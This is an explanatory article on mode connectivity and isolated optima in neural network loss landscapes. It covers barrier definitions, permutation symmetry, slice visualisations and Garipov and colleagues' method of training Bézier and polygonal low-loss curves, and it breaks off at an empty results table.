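# Mode connectivity and isolated optima in neural network loss landscapes

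## What does it mean for a trained network to be an isolated optimum?

Mode connectivity is the existence of a continuous path through the weights of a neural network that joins two separately trained networks and along which the loss stays low. Two research groups demonstrated it in 2018 for modern image classifiers. The straight line between two such networks usually does pass through weights with high loss, so the earlier view that high loss separates each trained network from every other was partly right. These networks are therefore usually isolated from each other if only straight paths count, but not if curved paths are allowed.

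### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds its bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each setting of all the weights and biases is a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each adjustable number. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, studied a network with about a million weights and biases.

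Training needs examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, and a score for how wrong the network is. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the standard form of the training loss, with $w$ here for the weights:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the function the network computes with weights $w$, and $\ell$ is the penalty on one example. For classifiers the penalty is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Many training runs also add weight decay, a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights.

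Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from small random weights. It computes the loss on a small random batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss, and repeats with a new batch. Because the starting weights and the batches are both random, two runs of the same program with different random seeds end at different points in weight space. Training error is the fraction of training examples that the finished network labels incorrectly. Test error is the same fraction for examples not used in training.

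Much of the evidence on mode connectivity comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small colour photographs. Each has 50,000 training images, divided into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. ImageNet, a harder benchmark, has roughly a million training images in 1,000 classes. Experiments often use VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks. A VGG network is a plain stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. A ResNet adds skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. A DenseNet passes the output of each layer to all later layers in the same block.

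### Modes, paths and barriers

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) describes a mode as "a well-trained parameter point that attains low loss". The term comes from statistics, where a mode is a peak of a probability distribution. In the Bayesian reading of training, weights with low loss have high probability given the data, so a minimum of the loss is a peak of the distribution over weights.

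"Mode" also has a second meaning in the literature. In a footnote, *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) defines a mode as a unique function, whatever weights produce it. Two points in weight space can compute the same function, so the number of modes can differ enormously between the two meanings. It is safer to call a distinct function a "function-space mode" and use "mode" alone for a point in weight space.

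The terms "optimum" and "minimum" also need some caution, because training may not end at one. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) acknowledged that a training run might end at a saddle point that SGD had failed to escape, where the loss still decreases in some direction.

The low-loss region is the set of points in weight space whose loss is at or below a chosen threshold. Two modes are connected if a continuous path between them, called a low-loss path, stays inside this region. A high enough threshold connects any two modes, so a claim of connectivity is meaningful only when the loss along the path stays close to the loss at its two ends.

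The simplest candidate is the straight line. For networks with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, it consists of the networks $(1-a)w_1 + a w_2$, where $a$ runs from 0 to 1 and the mixing happens weight by weight. The barrier measures how far the loss rises along it:

$$B = \max_{a \in [0,1]} \Big\{ L\big((1-a)w_1 + a w_2\big) - \big[(1-a)L(w_1) + a L(w_2)\big] \Big\}$$

The bracketed term on the right is the linear interpolation between the loss values at the two ends. Since the difference is zero at both ends, $B$ is never negative. The definition comes from Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, who use $L$ for the error rate as well as the loss.

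An older version, from Frankle and colleagues in 2020, subtracts the average of the two end losses from the highest loss on the line. Suppose one network has loss 0.1, the other has loss 0.5, and the loss climbs evenly from one to the other. The ramp version gives a barrier of 0. The averaging version gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, although there is no bump on the line. Entezari and colleagues changed the definition for this reason. The averaging version is still used, for example in *BUMP* (2026) and in Crisostomi's doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (2026), but both require the two end losses to be nearly equal, so the two formulas agree closely.

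When $B$ is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. A basin is a set of modes in which every pair has linear mode connectivity. The definition requires this of every pair because the loss may rise along the straight line from A to C even if the lines from A to B and from B to C are flat.

### Two neurons that trade places

A network with four weights is enough to produce a barrier, and every step can be done by hand. Take a single input $x$, two hidden ReLU neurons with input weights $u_1, u_2$ and output weights $v_1, v_2$, and no biases:

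$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 x)$$

When the input weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are also (1, −1), the network computes $f(x) = x$ everywhere. For positive $x$, only the first neuron is active, and the output is $x$. For negative $x$, only the second neuron is active. Its value is $-x$, and multiplying this by its output weight of −1 gives $x$.

If we swap the two neurons, each with its own connections, the input and output weights both become (−1, 1). The sum has the same two terms in the other order, so the function is still $f(x) = x$. In weight space, though, the point has moved a distance of 4, because each of the four weights has changed by 2.

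On the straight line between the two versions, the input weights are $(1-2a,\ -(1-2a))$ and so are the output weights. Working through the signs as before gives

$$f(x) = (1-2a)^2\, x$$

Let the training data be the inputs 1 and −1 with target $y = x$, and let the loss be the mean squared error. At position $a$, the loss is $\big(1-(1-2a)^2\big)^2$. It is 0 at either end, about 0.56 a quarter of the way along, and 1 in the middle, where averaging the two ends makes all four weights zero and the network outputs zero for every input. The barrier is therefore 1, even though both ends fit the data perfectly and compute the same function.

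The example is a case of permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the hidden neurons of a layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) write this in matrix form in *REPAIR*. If $W_k$ holds the weights into a layer and $W_{k+1}$ the weights out of it, they can be replaced with $PW_k$ and $W_{k+1}P^{-1}$ for any reordering matrix $P$. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it preserves the new order, and $P^{-1}$ then undoes the reordering in the next layer. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ orderings, and the total for a network is the product over its hidden layers. One layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and two such layers have about 13 trillion.

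This matters for separately trained networks because nothing in training favours one ordering of the neurons over another. Entezari and colleagues treat all permutations as equally likely outcomes of SGD. Two runs could learn the same features and show a large barrier only because they number them differently. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the barrier between real networks disappears when their neurons are matched first. The example also shows why the two uses of "mode" must be kept separate, since the original and swapped networks are two modes in weight space but one in function space.

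### Three senses of "isolated"

In mathematics, a point in a set is isolated if no other point of the set is nearby. ReLU networks almost never have isolated minima, because multiplying a neuron's input weight by any positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. In the two-neuron network, each perfect solution therefore lies on a continuous surface of perfect solutions. Weight decay penalises some rescaled copies more than others, because the penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights. Permuted copies have the same sum, so it penalises them equally. The claim that trained networks are isolated must therefore be about whole regions of weight space, and it can mean three different things.

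Two modes are **isolated by the straight line** when the barrier $B$ between them is large. This is the easiest kind of isolation to measure and the weakest, because it rules out only one route. In a minimal example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a linear model $y = pqx$ with two weights is trained to output 1 when $x = 1$. Every pair with $pq = 1$ has zero loss. The midpoint of the solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2) is (1.25, 1.25), whose product is about 1.56, so the squared error there is about 0.32. But the curve $pq = 1$ connects the two solutions at zero loss.

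A mode is **isolated by every continuous path** if every path from it to another mode, however curved, leaves the low-loss region. The natural way to measure this, used by Draxler and colleagues, is to find the path between the two modes whose highest loss is lowest. If even that path leaves the low-loss region, the modes lie in separate pieces of it.

The two-neuron network is isolated in this stronger sense too. To fit both inputs, it needs one neuron with a positive input weight and one with a negative input weight. Any continuous path from the original to the swapped version must take $u_1$ from 1 to −1, and so through 0. When $u_1 = 0$, the first neuron contributes nothing and the second responds to at most one of the two inputs. The network outputs 0 on the other input, where the target is 1 or −1, so the loss is at least ½. One path peaks at exactly ½. It shrinks $u_1$ to zero, flips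 the sign of $v_1$, gradually transfers the second neuron's contribution to the first, and then rebuilds the second neuron with its signs reversed. A curved path can therefore halve the rise in loss along the straight path but cannot eliminate it. With a spare third neuron, the two versions could be connected without any rise in loss.

The minima of linear networks can split in the same way. In the two-weight model, the curve $pq = 1$ has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and every path between them passes through $p = 0$, where the loss is 1. Goodfellow and colleagues had nevertheless described the minima of deep linear regression as one continuous manifold. A theorem in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that the zero-loss solutions of larger linear networks with invertible weight matrices can also form separate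 pieces that no zero-loss path joins. If the hidden layers have at least two neurons, permuting the neurons of one solution can always move it into the same piece as any other solution.

Finding one low-loss path between two modes proves that they are connected, but a failed search is only weak evidence that they are isolated in this sense. The search may have missed a path, and nobody can try every route through a million dimensions.

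A trained network is **isolated in practice** if noisy training, with a given learning rate, batch size and number of steps, does not take it to another optimum. This can happen even when a low-loss path connects the two. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) found that the curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises to the sides of such a path, is greater in the path's interior than at its ends. The noise in SGD then pushes a network back toward the ends, even where the loss along the path is nearly flat.

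A network isolated by every path is also isolated by the straight line, since the line is one of the paths. The $pq = 1$ curve is a counterexample to the converse. Neither kind of isolation implies isolation in practice, because noise can carry a network over a low ridge. Noise can also hold a network back where there is no ridge.

### The picture before 2018

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trace the belief in isolated optima to the observations that even simple networks have a great many local optima and that the loss is high on the line segment between two of them. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) cites work in which the number of minima can grow exponentially with a model's inputs, even when the model has a single neuron.

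Theory borrowed from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets, fit the picture of isolated optima. *Explorations on high dimensional landscapes* (2014) describes a surface with exponentially many critical points at about the same height, so that jumping out of one well only leads to another that is no better. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), by Choromanska and colleagues, draws on earlier analyses of random functions in which nearly all local minima have an error close to the best possible. That would explain why SGD succeeds wherever it lands, and it gave researchers little reason to ask whether the wells were connected. Huang and Deng caution that the assumptions behind the spin-glass analogy remain unverified for practical networks.

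Neither of the two observations listed by Garipov and colleagues rules out a curved path between optima. Everyday geometry also made optima seem isolated, because on a map of hills, a ridge that blocks the direct route between two valleys often runs a long way to either side. Pictures of loss landscapes show separate hollows, but they too are two-dimensional. A space of a million dimensions has far more directions in which a path might go around a ridge.

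In *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (2016), Freeman and Bruna proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the low-loss region approaches a single connected piece as the layer grows wider. They had less success finding actual paths through this region on larger problems. According to Garipov and colleagues, they struggled to find paths on CIFAR-10 that kept test accuracy at even 80%.

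For modern deep networks, Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues asked in 2018 whether a curved path could avoid the high-loss region between two modes, and how simple such a path could be. In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) asked what overall shape of the low-loss region would produce high loss along straight lines between modes but low loss along curved paths, and whether that shape would connect more than two modes. Fort and colleagues studied the networks' predictions rather than their weights. They asked whether separately trained networks compute different functions even when a low-loss path connects them, and whether that is why deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several such networks, work as well as they do.

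## What do straight lines and flat slices through weight space show?

Because a surface over a million dimensions can't be drawn, researchers choose a line or a plane through weight space and compute the network's loss at many points on it. Early plots of this kind gave evidence that trained networks are isolated. Later plots showed the same pair of networks isolated in one plane and connected in another.

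### The one-dimensional test

Goodfellow and colleagues first measured the loss along a straight line from a network's random starting weights to its weights at the end of training. Their seven models included fully connected networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a recurrent language model. On most of these lines the loss fell smoothly all the way. For one MNIST network, they checked 200 points along the whole line and 200 more in each of its first and last hundredths, and found no small bumps. The loss for the CIFAR-10 network rose slightly near the start. The line for the MP-DBM, a generative model, had a second minimum at high loss partway along, but the actual training path, which is not straight, stayed well away from it. They concluded that SGD succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize".

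When they instead ran the line between two networks trained with different random seeds, the loss rose and then fell, with minima only at the two ends. They suspected that the two solutions were equally good and differed only in how each run had broken the symmetry among its neurons, much as the two-neuron network differs from its swapped copy.

Straight lines from the initial to the final weights look less simple in larger networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed the MNIST result. But for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the test loss stayed near its starting value for most of the line and dropped only close to the end. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 100 evenly spaced points were too few to show any drop before the final network. Frankle also tried lines that began later in training. On CIFAR-10, lines starting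 from about step 16 of 62,560 crossed a rise in loss on the way to the final network. The rise disappeared only for lines starting after about step 8,000 for VGG-16 and step 2,000 for ResNet-20. The smooth descent from initialization may therefore reflect how bad an untrained network is more than how simple the landscape is.

Training settings also affect whether the loss rises on the start-to-end line. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, trained small classifiers with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. When SGD used a learning rate of 0.1 or below, the loss never rose on the line. At a learning rate of 1, it rose somewhere on the line for 83% of the networks. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, it rose for 100% of the networks at a learning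 rate of 0.03. All of these networks reached a low training loss, so a rise on the line does not mean that the task is hard.

Lucas and colleagues also proved that a squared-error loss falls all along the line if the path traced by the network's outputs turns through less than a right angle in total. Outputs that head away from the target at any point must turn by at least a right angle to reach it.

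In their experiments, networks that had moved farther from their starting weights were more likely to show a rise in loss along the line from start to end. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found that distance did not reliably predict a rise, and that the shape of the loss along the line did not reliably predict test accuracy. In one experiment, they restarted training ResNet-18 from the weights at the top of the bump in runs that had one. The new networks were more accurate than the originals, and the loss along their own start-to-end lines had no bump.

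Lucas and colleagues trained ten classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They interpolated linearly between every pair of initializations, from every initialization to every trained network, and between every pair of trained networks. Barriers appeared only between trained networks. The loss fell along the straight line from an initialization to a trained network, even when the two came from different runs. Two of these lines can therefore connect two trained networks through a shared initialization, but the loss along that path rises to the level of an untrained network.

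### How high the barriers are

Garipov and colleagues measured the line between separately trained networks for a range of models, at 121 evenly spaced points.

| Network | Dataset | Test error at the ends | Worst test error on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 6.9–7.0% | 90% |
| ResNet-158 | CIFAR-10 | 5.6–5.7% | 80% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.5–4.6% | 66.6% |
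| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 29.4–29.9% | 99% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% |

In the middle of the CIFAR-10 line, VGG-16 does no better than chance, which is 90% error for ten equally common classes. The residual networks do somewhat better, and Garipov and colleagues took this as a sign that residual networks have more regular loss surfaces. The mean test error over the whole line, 64% for VGG-16 and 21% for ResNet-158, supports this more strongly than the peak error does. If the error were always either at its end value or at its peak, the peak would take up about two-thirds of the VGG-16 line but only a fifth of the ResNet-158 line. The comparison is not clean, though, because their VGG-16 had no batch normalisation, which is a standard part of ResNets. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's error also peaks close to chance.

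MNIST is the exception, because the test error only doubles, to 3.2%, although the training loss rises from 0.018 to 0.657. A barrier can be much higher in loss than in error because the loss also rises when the network becomes less confident about images it still labels correctly.

The barrier also appears in networks trained on text. Garipov and colleagues trained two recurrent networks to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, and lower is better. Test perplexity rose from about 79 at the ends of the line to 616 at its worst point, equivalent to a rise in cross-entropy from 4.4 to 6.4.

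### Drawing a plane through three networks

Three points fix a plane. Given three weight vectors $w_1, w_2, w_3$, Garipov and colleagues construct two directions at right angles:

$$u = w_2 - w_1, \qquad v = (w_3 - w_1) - \frac{\langle w_3 - w_1,\ w_2 - w_1\rangle}{\lVert w_2 - w_1\rVert^2}\,(w_2 - w_1)$$

The angle brackets stand for multiplying matching weights and adding the products. The subtraction removes the part of $w_3 - w_1$ that points along $u$. Dividing $u$ and $v$ by their lengths gives $\hat u$ and $\hat v$. Each grid point $(x, y)$ in the picture represents the network with weights $w_1 + x\hat u + y\hat v$, and its colour shows that network's loss.

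Suppose each network has three weights, with $w_1 = (1,1,0)$, $w_2 = (4,5,0)$ and $w_3 = (6,1,3)$. Then $u = (3,4,0)$, which has length 5. The difference $w_3 - w_1$ is $(5,0,3)$, and its dot product with $u$ is 15. Dividing by 25 gives 0.6, so $v = (5,0,3) - 0.6\,(3,4,0) = (3.2, -2.4, 3)$, which also has length 5. The three networks appear in the picture at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (3, 5). The picture preserves distances within the plane. For example, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are $\sqrt{29}$ apart both in weight space and in the picture.

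The colours on the plane don't show the loss of networks outside it. The network (5.8, −2.6, −8), for example, is 10 units from the plane, but its projection lands exactly on $w_1$, where the colour shows only the loss of $w_1$. *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) raises this problem for training paths drawn over a loss picture. It addresses the problem by learning the two directions so that the projected points fall as close as possible to the real ones.

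The third point can also be the origin, where every weight is zero. Fort and colleagues use it to make a radial slice, which contains every combination $a w_1 + b w_2$ of two trained networks' weights. Distance from the origin measures the overall size of the weights. Weights grow during training, so two separate runs appear as two paths leading outward, and accuracy climbs to a similar level along both. Fort and colleagues also coloured the slice by how often the network at each point predicts the same labels as either trained network.

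Fort and Jastrzebski instead took slices across the outward direction. They plotted the training loss around three separately trained networks at four distances from the origin, each corresponding to a different stage of training. Each slice shows three separate patches of low loss, which form three outward-running tunnels when the slices are stacked.

Scaling alone could produce some of this radial pattern. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales all the outputs by a common positive factor. The predicted labels do not change, so accuracy is constant along each ray from the origin. This cannot fully explain the tunnels, because Fort and Jastrzebski plotted loss rather than accuracy and mainly used a different nonlinearity, tanh.

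### Random directions and filter normalisation

Researchers often visualize the loss around a single trained network $w$ by choosing two random directions $\delta$ and $\eta$ and plotting $L(w + a\delta + b\eta)$. Rescaled copies of a ReLU network can produce different plots even though they compute the same function, because the effect of a random step depends on the scale of the weights. If a copy has one layer's weights 10 times larger and the next layer's 10 times smaller, a step of fixed length becomes much smaller relative to the first layer's weights and much larger relative to the second's.

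Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, showed that the width of a valley in such plots can be misleading. They trained a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, and plotted the loss along the line through the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch one in a narrow valley. With weight decay, the widths were reversed, although the small-batch network had the lower test error both times. The widths mostly reflected the size of the weights. Smaller batches mean more updates per pass through the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights more, and a step of fixed size is then larger relative to the weights and disturbs them more.

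Their remedy, filter normalisation, rescales the random direction piece by piece:

$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}\,\lVert w_{i,j}\rVert$$

Here $w_{i,j}$ holds the weights of filter $j$ in layer $i$, or of one neuron in a fully connected layer, and $d_{i,j}$ is the matching piece of the random direction. Each filter's random change has the same length as the filter itself, so a filter of length 0.1 gets a change of length 0.1. In plots drawn this way, flatter-looking solutions had lower test error. A widely known pair of these plots shows the loss surface of a 56-layer ResNet as a smooth bowl with skip connections and as jagged terrain without them.

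*Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) points out that, even with filter normalisation, the picture depends on which random directions are drawn. The normalisation also controls the size of the change to the weights but not the effect of that change on the outputs, and *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports networks whose layer outputs explode despite it.

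### What a slice can prove

Garipov and colleagues plotted the loss on three planes through the same two ResNet-164 networks, trained on CIFAR-100. In the first plane, the third point is another separately trained network, and there are three regions of low loss separated by high loss. In the other two planes, the third point comes from a search for a curved path, and a band of low loss connects the two networks. All three planes contain the straight line between the two networks, with the same barrier on it, and differ only in the loss away from that line.

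Similarly, if a knife cuts down through the middle of a ring doughnut, the cut face is two separate discs, although dough joins them on both sides of the knife.

A low-loss path within a plane is also a path in weight space, so a single plot of the loss on a plane can show that two networks are connected, provided the grid is fine enough to detect narrow ridges. If the plot shows no such path, that rules out only paths that stay in the plane. Li and colleagues give the typical cosine of the angle between two random directions in $n$ dimensions as about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. For a million weights this is about 0.0008, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular. A plane that contains the straight line between the networks and one random direction will therefore almost certainly miss a low-loss path that bends away from the line, because the random direction will be almost perpendicular to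 the direction of the bend.

Training paths are nearly invisible in random planes for the same reason. When Li and colleagues projected SGD's path onto two random directions, they saw almost none of its movement. Planes fitted to the path itself captured 40% to 90% of its variation.

### Why almost any good point looks like the bottom of a bowl

Random planes have a second defect, which makes networks look more isolated than they are. Take a step of length $r$ from the point $w$ in a direction $s$ of length 1. For small steps,

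$$L(w + rs) \approx L(w) + r\,\langle g, s\rangle + \frac{r^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \lambda_i s_i^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures in $D$ perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of the Hessian), and $s_i$ is the component of $s$ in the $i$-th of them. If $s$ is random, each $s_i^2$ is $1/D$ on average. The sum is then close to the average curvature, almost regardless of which direction comes up. The gradient term is usually small, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient as well.

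Suppose a network with a million weights has curvature 100 in 1,000 perpendicular directions and zero in the other 999,000. A random direction then has a curvature of about 0.1, which typically varies by only about 4.5% from one draw to the next. Random planes therefore show a round bowl, although the loss is flat in 99.9% of the perpendicular directions. If half a million of the flat directions had curvature −0.1 instead, the average would still be positive, at 0.05. The point would still look like a minimum in random planes, even though the loss would decrease along half a million perpendicular directions.

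Li and colleagues recognised this problem and noted that a convex-looking plot shows only that the average curvature is positive. They therefore computed the most negative and most positive curvatures across their plots. For a DenseNet, the most negative curvature stayed below 1% of the size of the most positive over a large region. This rules out strong downward curvature, but the invented network above would pass the same test with a ratio of 0.1%. The test also gives no information about flat directions, which are the ones that matter for connectivity.

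A point can look like the bottom of a circular well even if it is not a minimum. Fort and Jastrzebski considered a point a short distance from a low-loss region that extends very far in most directions. In their simplified model of the landscape, the loss increased at about the same rate in every random direction from such a point. They saw the same effect in real networks. It could also explain why extended regions look like narrow tunnels in Fort and Jastrzebski's own cuts through the landscape.

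Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, provide an example, though they do not present it as one. Physics-informed networks learn to satisfy a differential equation rather than to fit labelled examples. For a one-dimensional equation and a network of a few hundred weights, the loss around the solution looked smooth and convex in all nine random planes. They then moved away from a solution in 500 steps, each in the direction of least curvature. The loss changed by less than $10^{-9}$, even though the path reached a distance of about 20, two and a half times the length of the solution's weight vector. When they plotted the loss on a plane containing a direction that leaves the network's output unchanged, it formed a trench that extends without limit both ways.

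The straight-line tests gave familiar results on these networks. The loss fell steadily along all 60 lines from starting to final weights for the one-dimensional equation, and along 18 of 20 for a harder problem about a twisted elastic disc. Pairs of solutions had a barrier on the straight line between them and a flat curved path around it. For the disc, though, the search for a curve often failed unless the second network's starting weights were a slightly perturbed copy of the first's. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard leave open whether the search missed a path or none exists. They also argue that their pictures challenge the common view that these loss landscapes are rough, but the random planes are weak support for this because such planes readily look smooth. They acknowledge that they built the equation's boundary conditions into the network, which may have made the loss simpler.

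Even an accurate measurement of the curvature around one network does not show whether a low-loss path connects it to others. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained thousands of networks of different widths and with different batch sizes. Some combinations of width and batch size gave nearly the same curvature, but only some of these produced networks joined by a curved low-loss path. For the rest, the search for such a path left a barrier, and test accuracy was lower.

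Newer tools choose their directions more deliberately. *Landscaper* (2026) uses the directions of greatest curvature and summarises the sampled region as a merge tree, which records the loss level at which separate low-loss areas join. Unlike a contour plot, a merge tree also works in more than two dimensions. But the loss rises fastest along the directions of greatest curvature, and a low-loss path has to leave a mode along a flat one, so this choice can also miss the path. Finding it requires a search that bends the path to keep the loss low.

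## How did Garipov and colleagues find low-loss curves between networks?

Garipov and colleagues trained a path much as one trains a network. They fixed two trained networks as its endpoints and used SGD to move a single bend between them until the networks along the path had low loss.

### Training the bend

Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the two ends and $\theta$ the bend. The bend is itself a full set of weights, so a network with a million weights gives a search with a million unknowns. A position $t$ runs from 0 at the first network to 1 at the second, and $\phi_\theta(t)$ is the network at that position. Garipov and colleagues used two shapes. The polygonal chain consists of two straight pieces that meet at $\theta$:

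$$\phi_\theta(t) = \begin{cases} 2\big(t\,\theta + (0.5 - t)\,w_1\big), & 0 \le t \le 0.5 \\ 2\big((t - 0.5)\,w_2 + (1 - t)\,\theta\big), & 0.5 \le t \le 1 \end{cases}$$

The quadratic Bézier curve is smooth:

$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\, w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\, w_2$$

The chain passes through $\theta$ at $t = 0.5$, while the Bézier curve only bends toward it. At $t = 0.5$, the Bézier curve is halfway between $\theta$ and the midpoint of the straight line from $w_1$ to $w_2$. Each curve lies in the plane through $w_1$, $w_2$ and $\theta$, so a plot of that plane can show the whole path.

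The search starts with $\theta$ at the midpoint of the straight line and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a position $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Mix $w_1$, $\theta$ and $w_2$ by the formula to get the network $\phi_\theta(t)$.
3. Compute the loss of that network on a random batch of training data, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights.
4. Multiply the gradient by the share of $\theta$ in the mix, and move $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction.

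The multiplication in step 4 is the chain rule. If $\theta$ makes up 40% of the mix, moving $\theta$ by 1 moves the network by 0.4. The share of $\theta$ is $2t(1-t)$ on the Bézier curve, while on the chain it is $2t$ in the first half and $2(1-t)$ in the second. It shrinks to zero at both ends, so a $t$ drawn close to either end barely moves $\theta$.

The method can be worked out by hand for the two-weight model $y = pqx$, which has zero loss wherever $pq = 1$. With ends at (2, ½) and (½, 2), the bend starts at (1.25, 1.25), where the squared error is 0.32. If the first draw is $t = 0.5$, the sampled network is the bend itself. The gradient of $(pq-1)^2$ is about 1.41 for each weight, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the bend to about (1.11, 1.11), where the error is 0.05. If later steps bring the bend to (1, 1), the loss on the chain peaks at about 0.016, a twentieth of the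 peak on the straight line. A Bézier curve with $\theta$ at (0.75, 0.75) follows the curve $pq = 1$ more closely, and its loss peaks at about 0.0002.

### Two ways to average the loss

There are two natural ways to define the average loss of a curve. The first gives equal weight to stretches of equal length:

$$\hat\ell(\theta) = \frac{\int_0^1 L(\phi_\theta(t))\,\lVert\phi_\theta'(t)\rVert\,dt}{\int_0^1 \lVert\phi_\theta'(t)\rVert\,dt}$$

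Here $\lVert\phi_\theta'(t)\rVert$ is the speed at which the network moves through weight space as $t$ increases, and the denominator is the length of the curve. Dividing by the length makes the result independent of how fast $t$ runs along different stretches, as *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) explains. Garipov and colleagues actually minimised a simpler average, which gives equal weight to equal stretches of $t$:

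$$\ell(\theta) = \int_0^1 L(\phi_\theta(t))\,dt$$

On a chain with one leg of length 10 and another of length 30, the short leg has a quarter of the weight in the first average and half in the second. The two averages are equal if the legs are the same length.

The second average is easier to minimise because $t$ always has the same distribution, so the gradient at a randomly drawn $t$ is, on average, the gradient of $\ell(\theta)$. With the first average, moving the bend changes the lengths of the legs and therefore how likely each $t$ should be. This makes the gradient intractable for Bézier curves, and Garipov and colleagues found the second average more stable for chains. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) start from the first average, then assume constant speed along the curve, which makes the two averages equal.

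Garipov and colleagues computed both averages on the finished curves and found them nearly equal. The largest gap is 0.033 against 0.038, for a Bézier curve between Wide ResNets. The 0.038 is probably a misprint, since it is also the highest loss on that curve.

Neither average limits how high the loss can peak along the curve. A spike that raises the loss by 2 over 1% of the curve adds only 0.02 to the average. Garipov and colleagues therefore had to check for peaks afterwards, at 121 evenly spaced values of $t$.

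### Batch normalisation and cost

Networks with batch normalisation need an extra step before anyone can test a point on the curve. The operation transforms each output $x$ of a layer into

$$\hat x = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch. At test time, the network uses running averages that it collected during training. A network in the middle of a curve has no running averages, because training visited it at most in passing.

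The statistics of the two end networks are a poor substitute for those of a network between them. On straight lines between networks with matched neurons, Jordan and colleagues found that the outputs of hidden neurons typically vary much less than they do at either end. In the first layer, this happens because averaging the two networks' weights also averages each neuron's two outputs before the nonlinear function. If the two outputs are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Dividing by 1 instead of 0.71 leaves the signal too weak for the next layer.

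Garipov and colleagues recomputed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each tested point with one more pass over the data, so a grid of 121 points needs 121 extra passes.

Each training step in the search adds only a weighted sum of three sets of weights before the usual computation and one multiplication of the gradient after it. An epoch, which is one pass through the training data, usually took less than 50% longer than in ordinary training. When Anokhin and Yarotsky (2020) reran the method in *Low-loss connection of weight vectors*, they trained each CIFAR-10 curve for 200 epochs. If each epoch takes 50% longer, that is as much time as 300 epochs of ordinary training, in addition to the time needed to train the two end networks.

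### How low the curves are

Garipov and colleagues trained one pair of networks for each row below and connected the two networks with both kinds of curve. Their loss includes weight decay.

| Network | Dataset | Loss at the ends | Highest loss, Bézier | Highest loss, chain | Test error at the ends | Worst test error, Bézier | Worst test error, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
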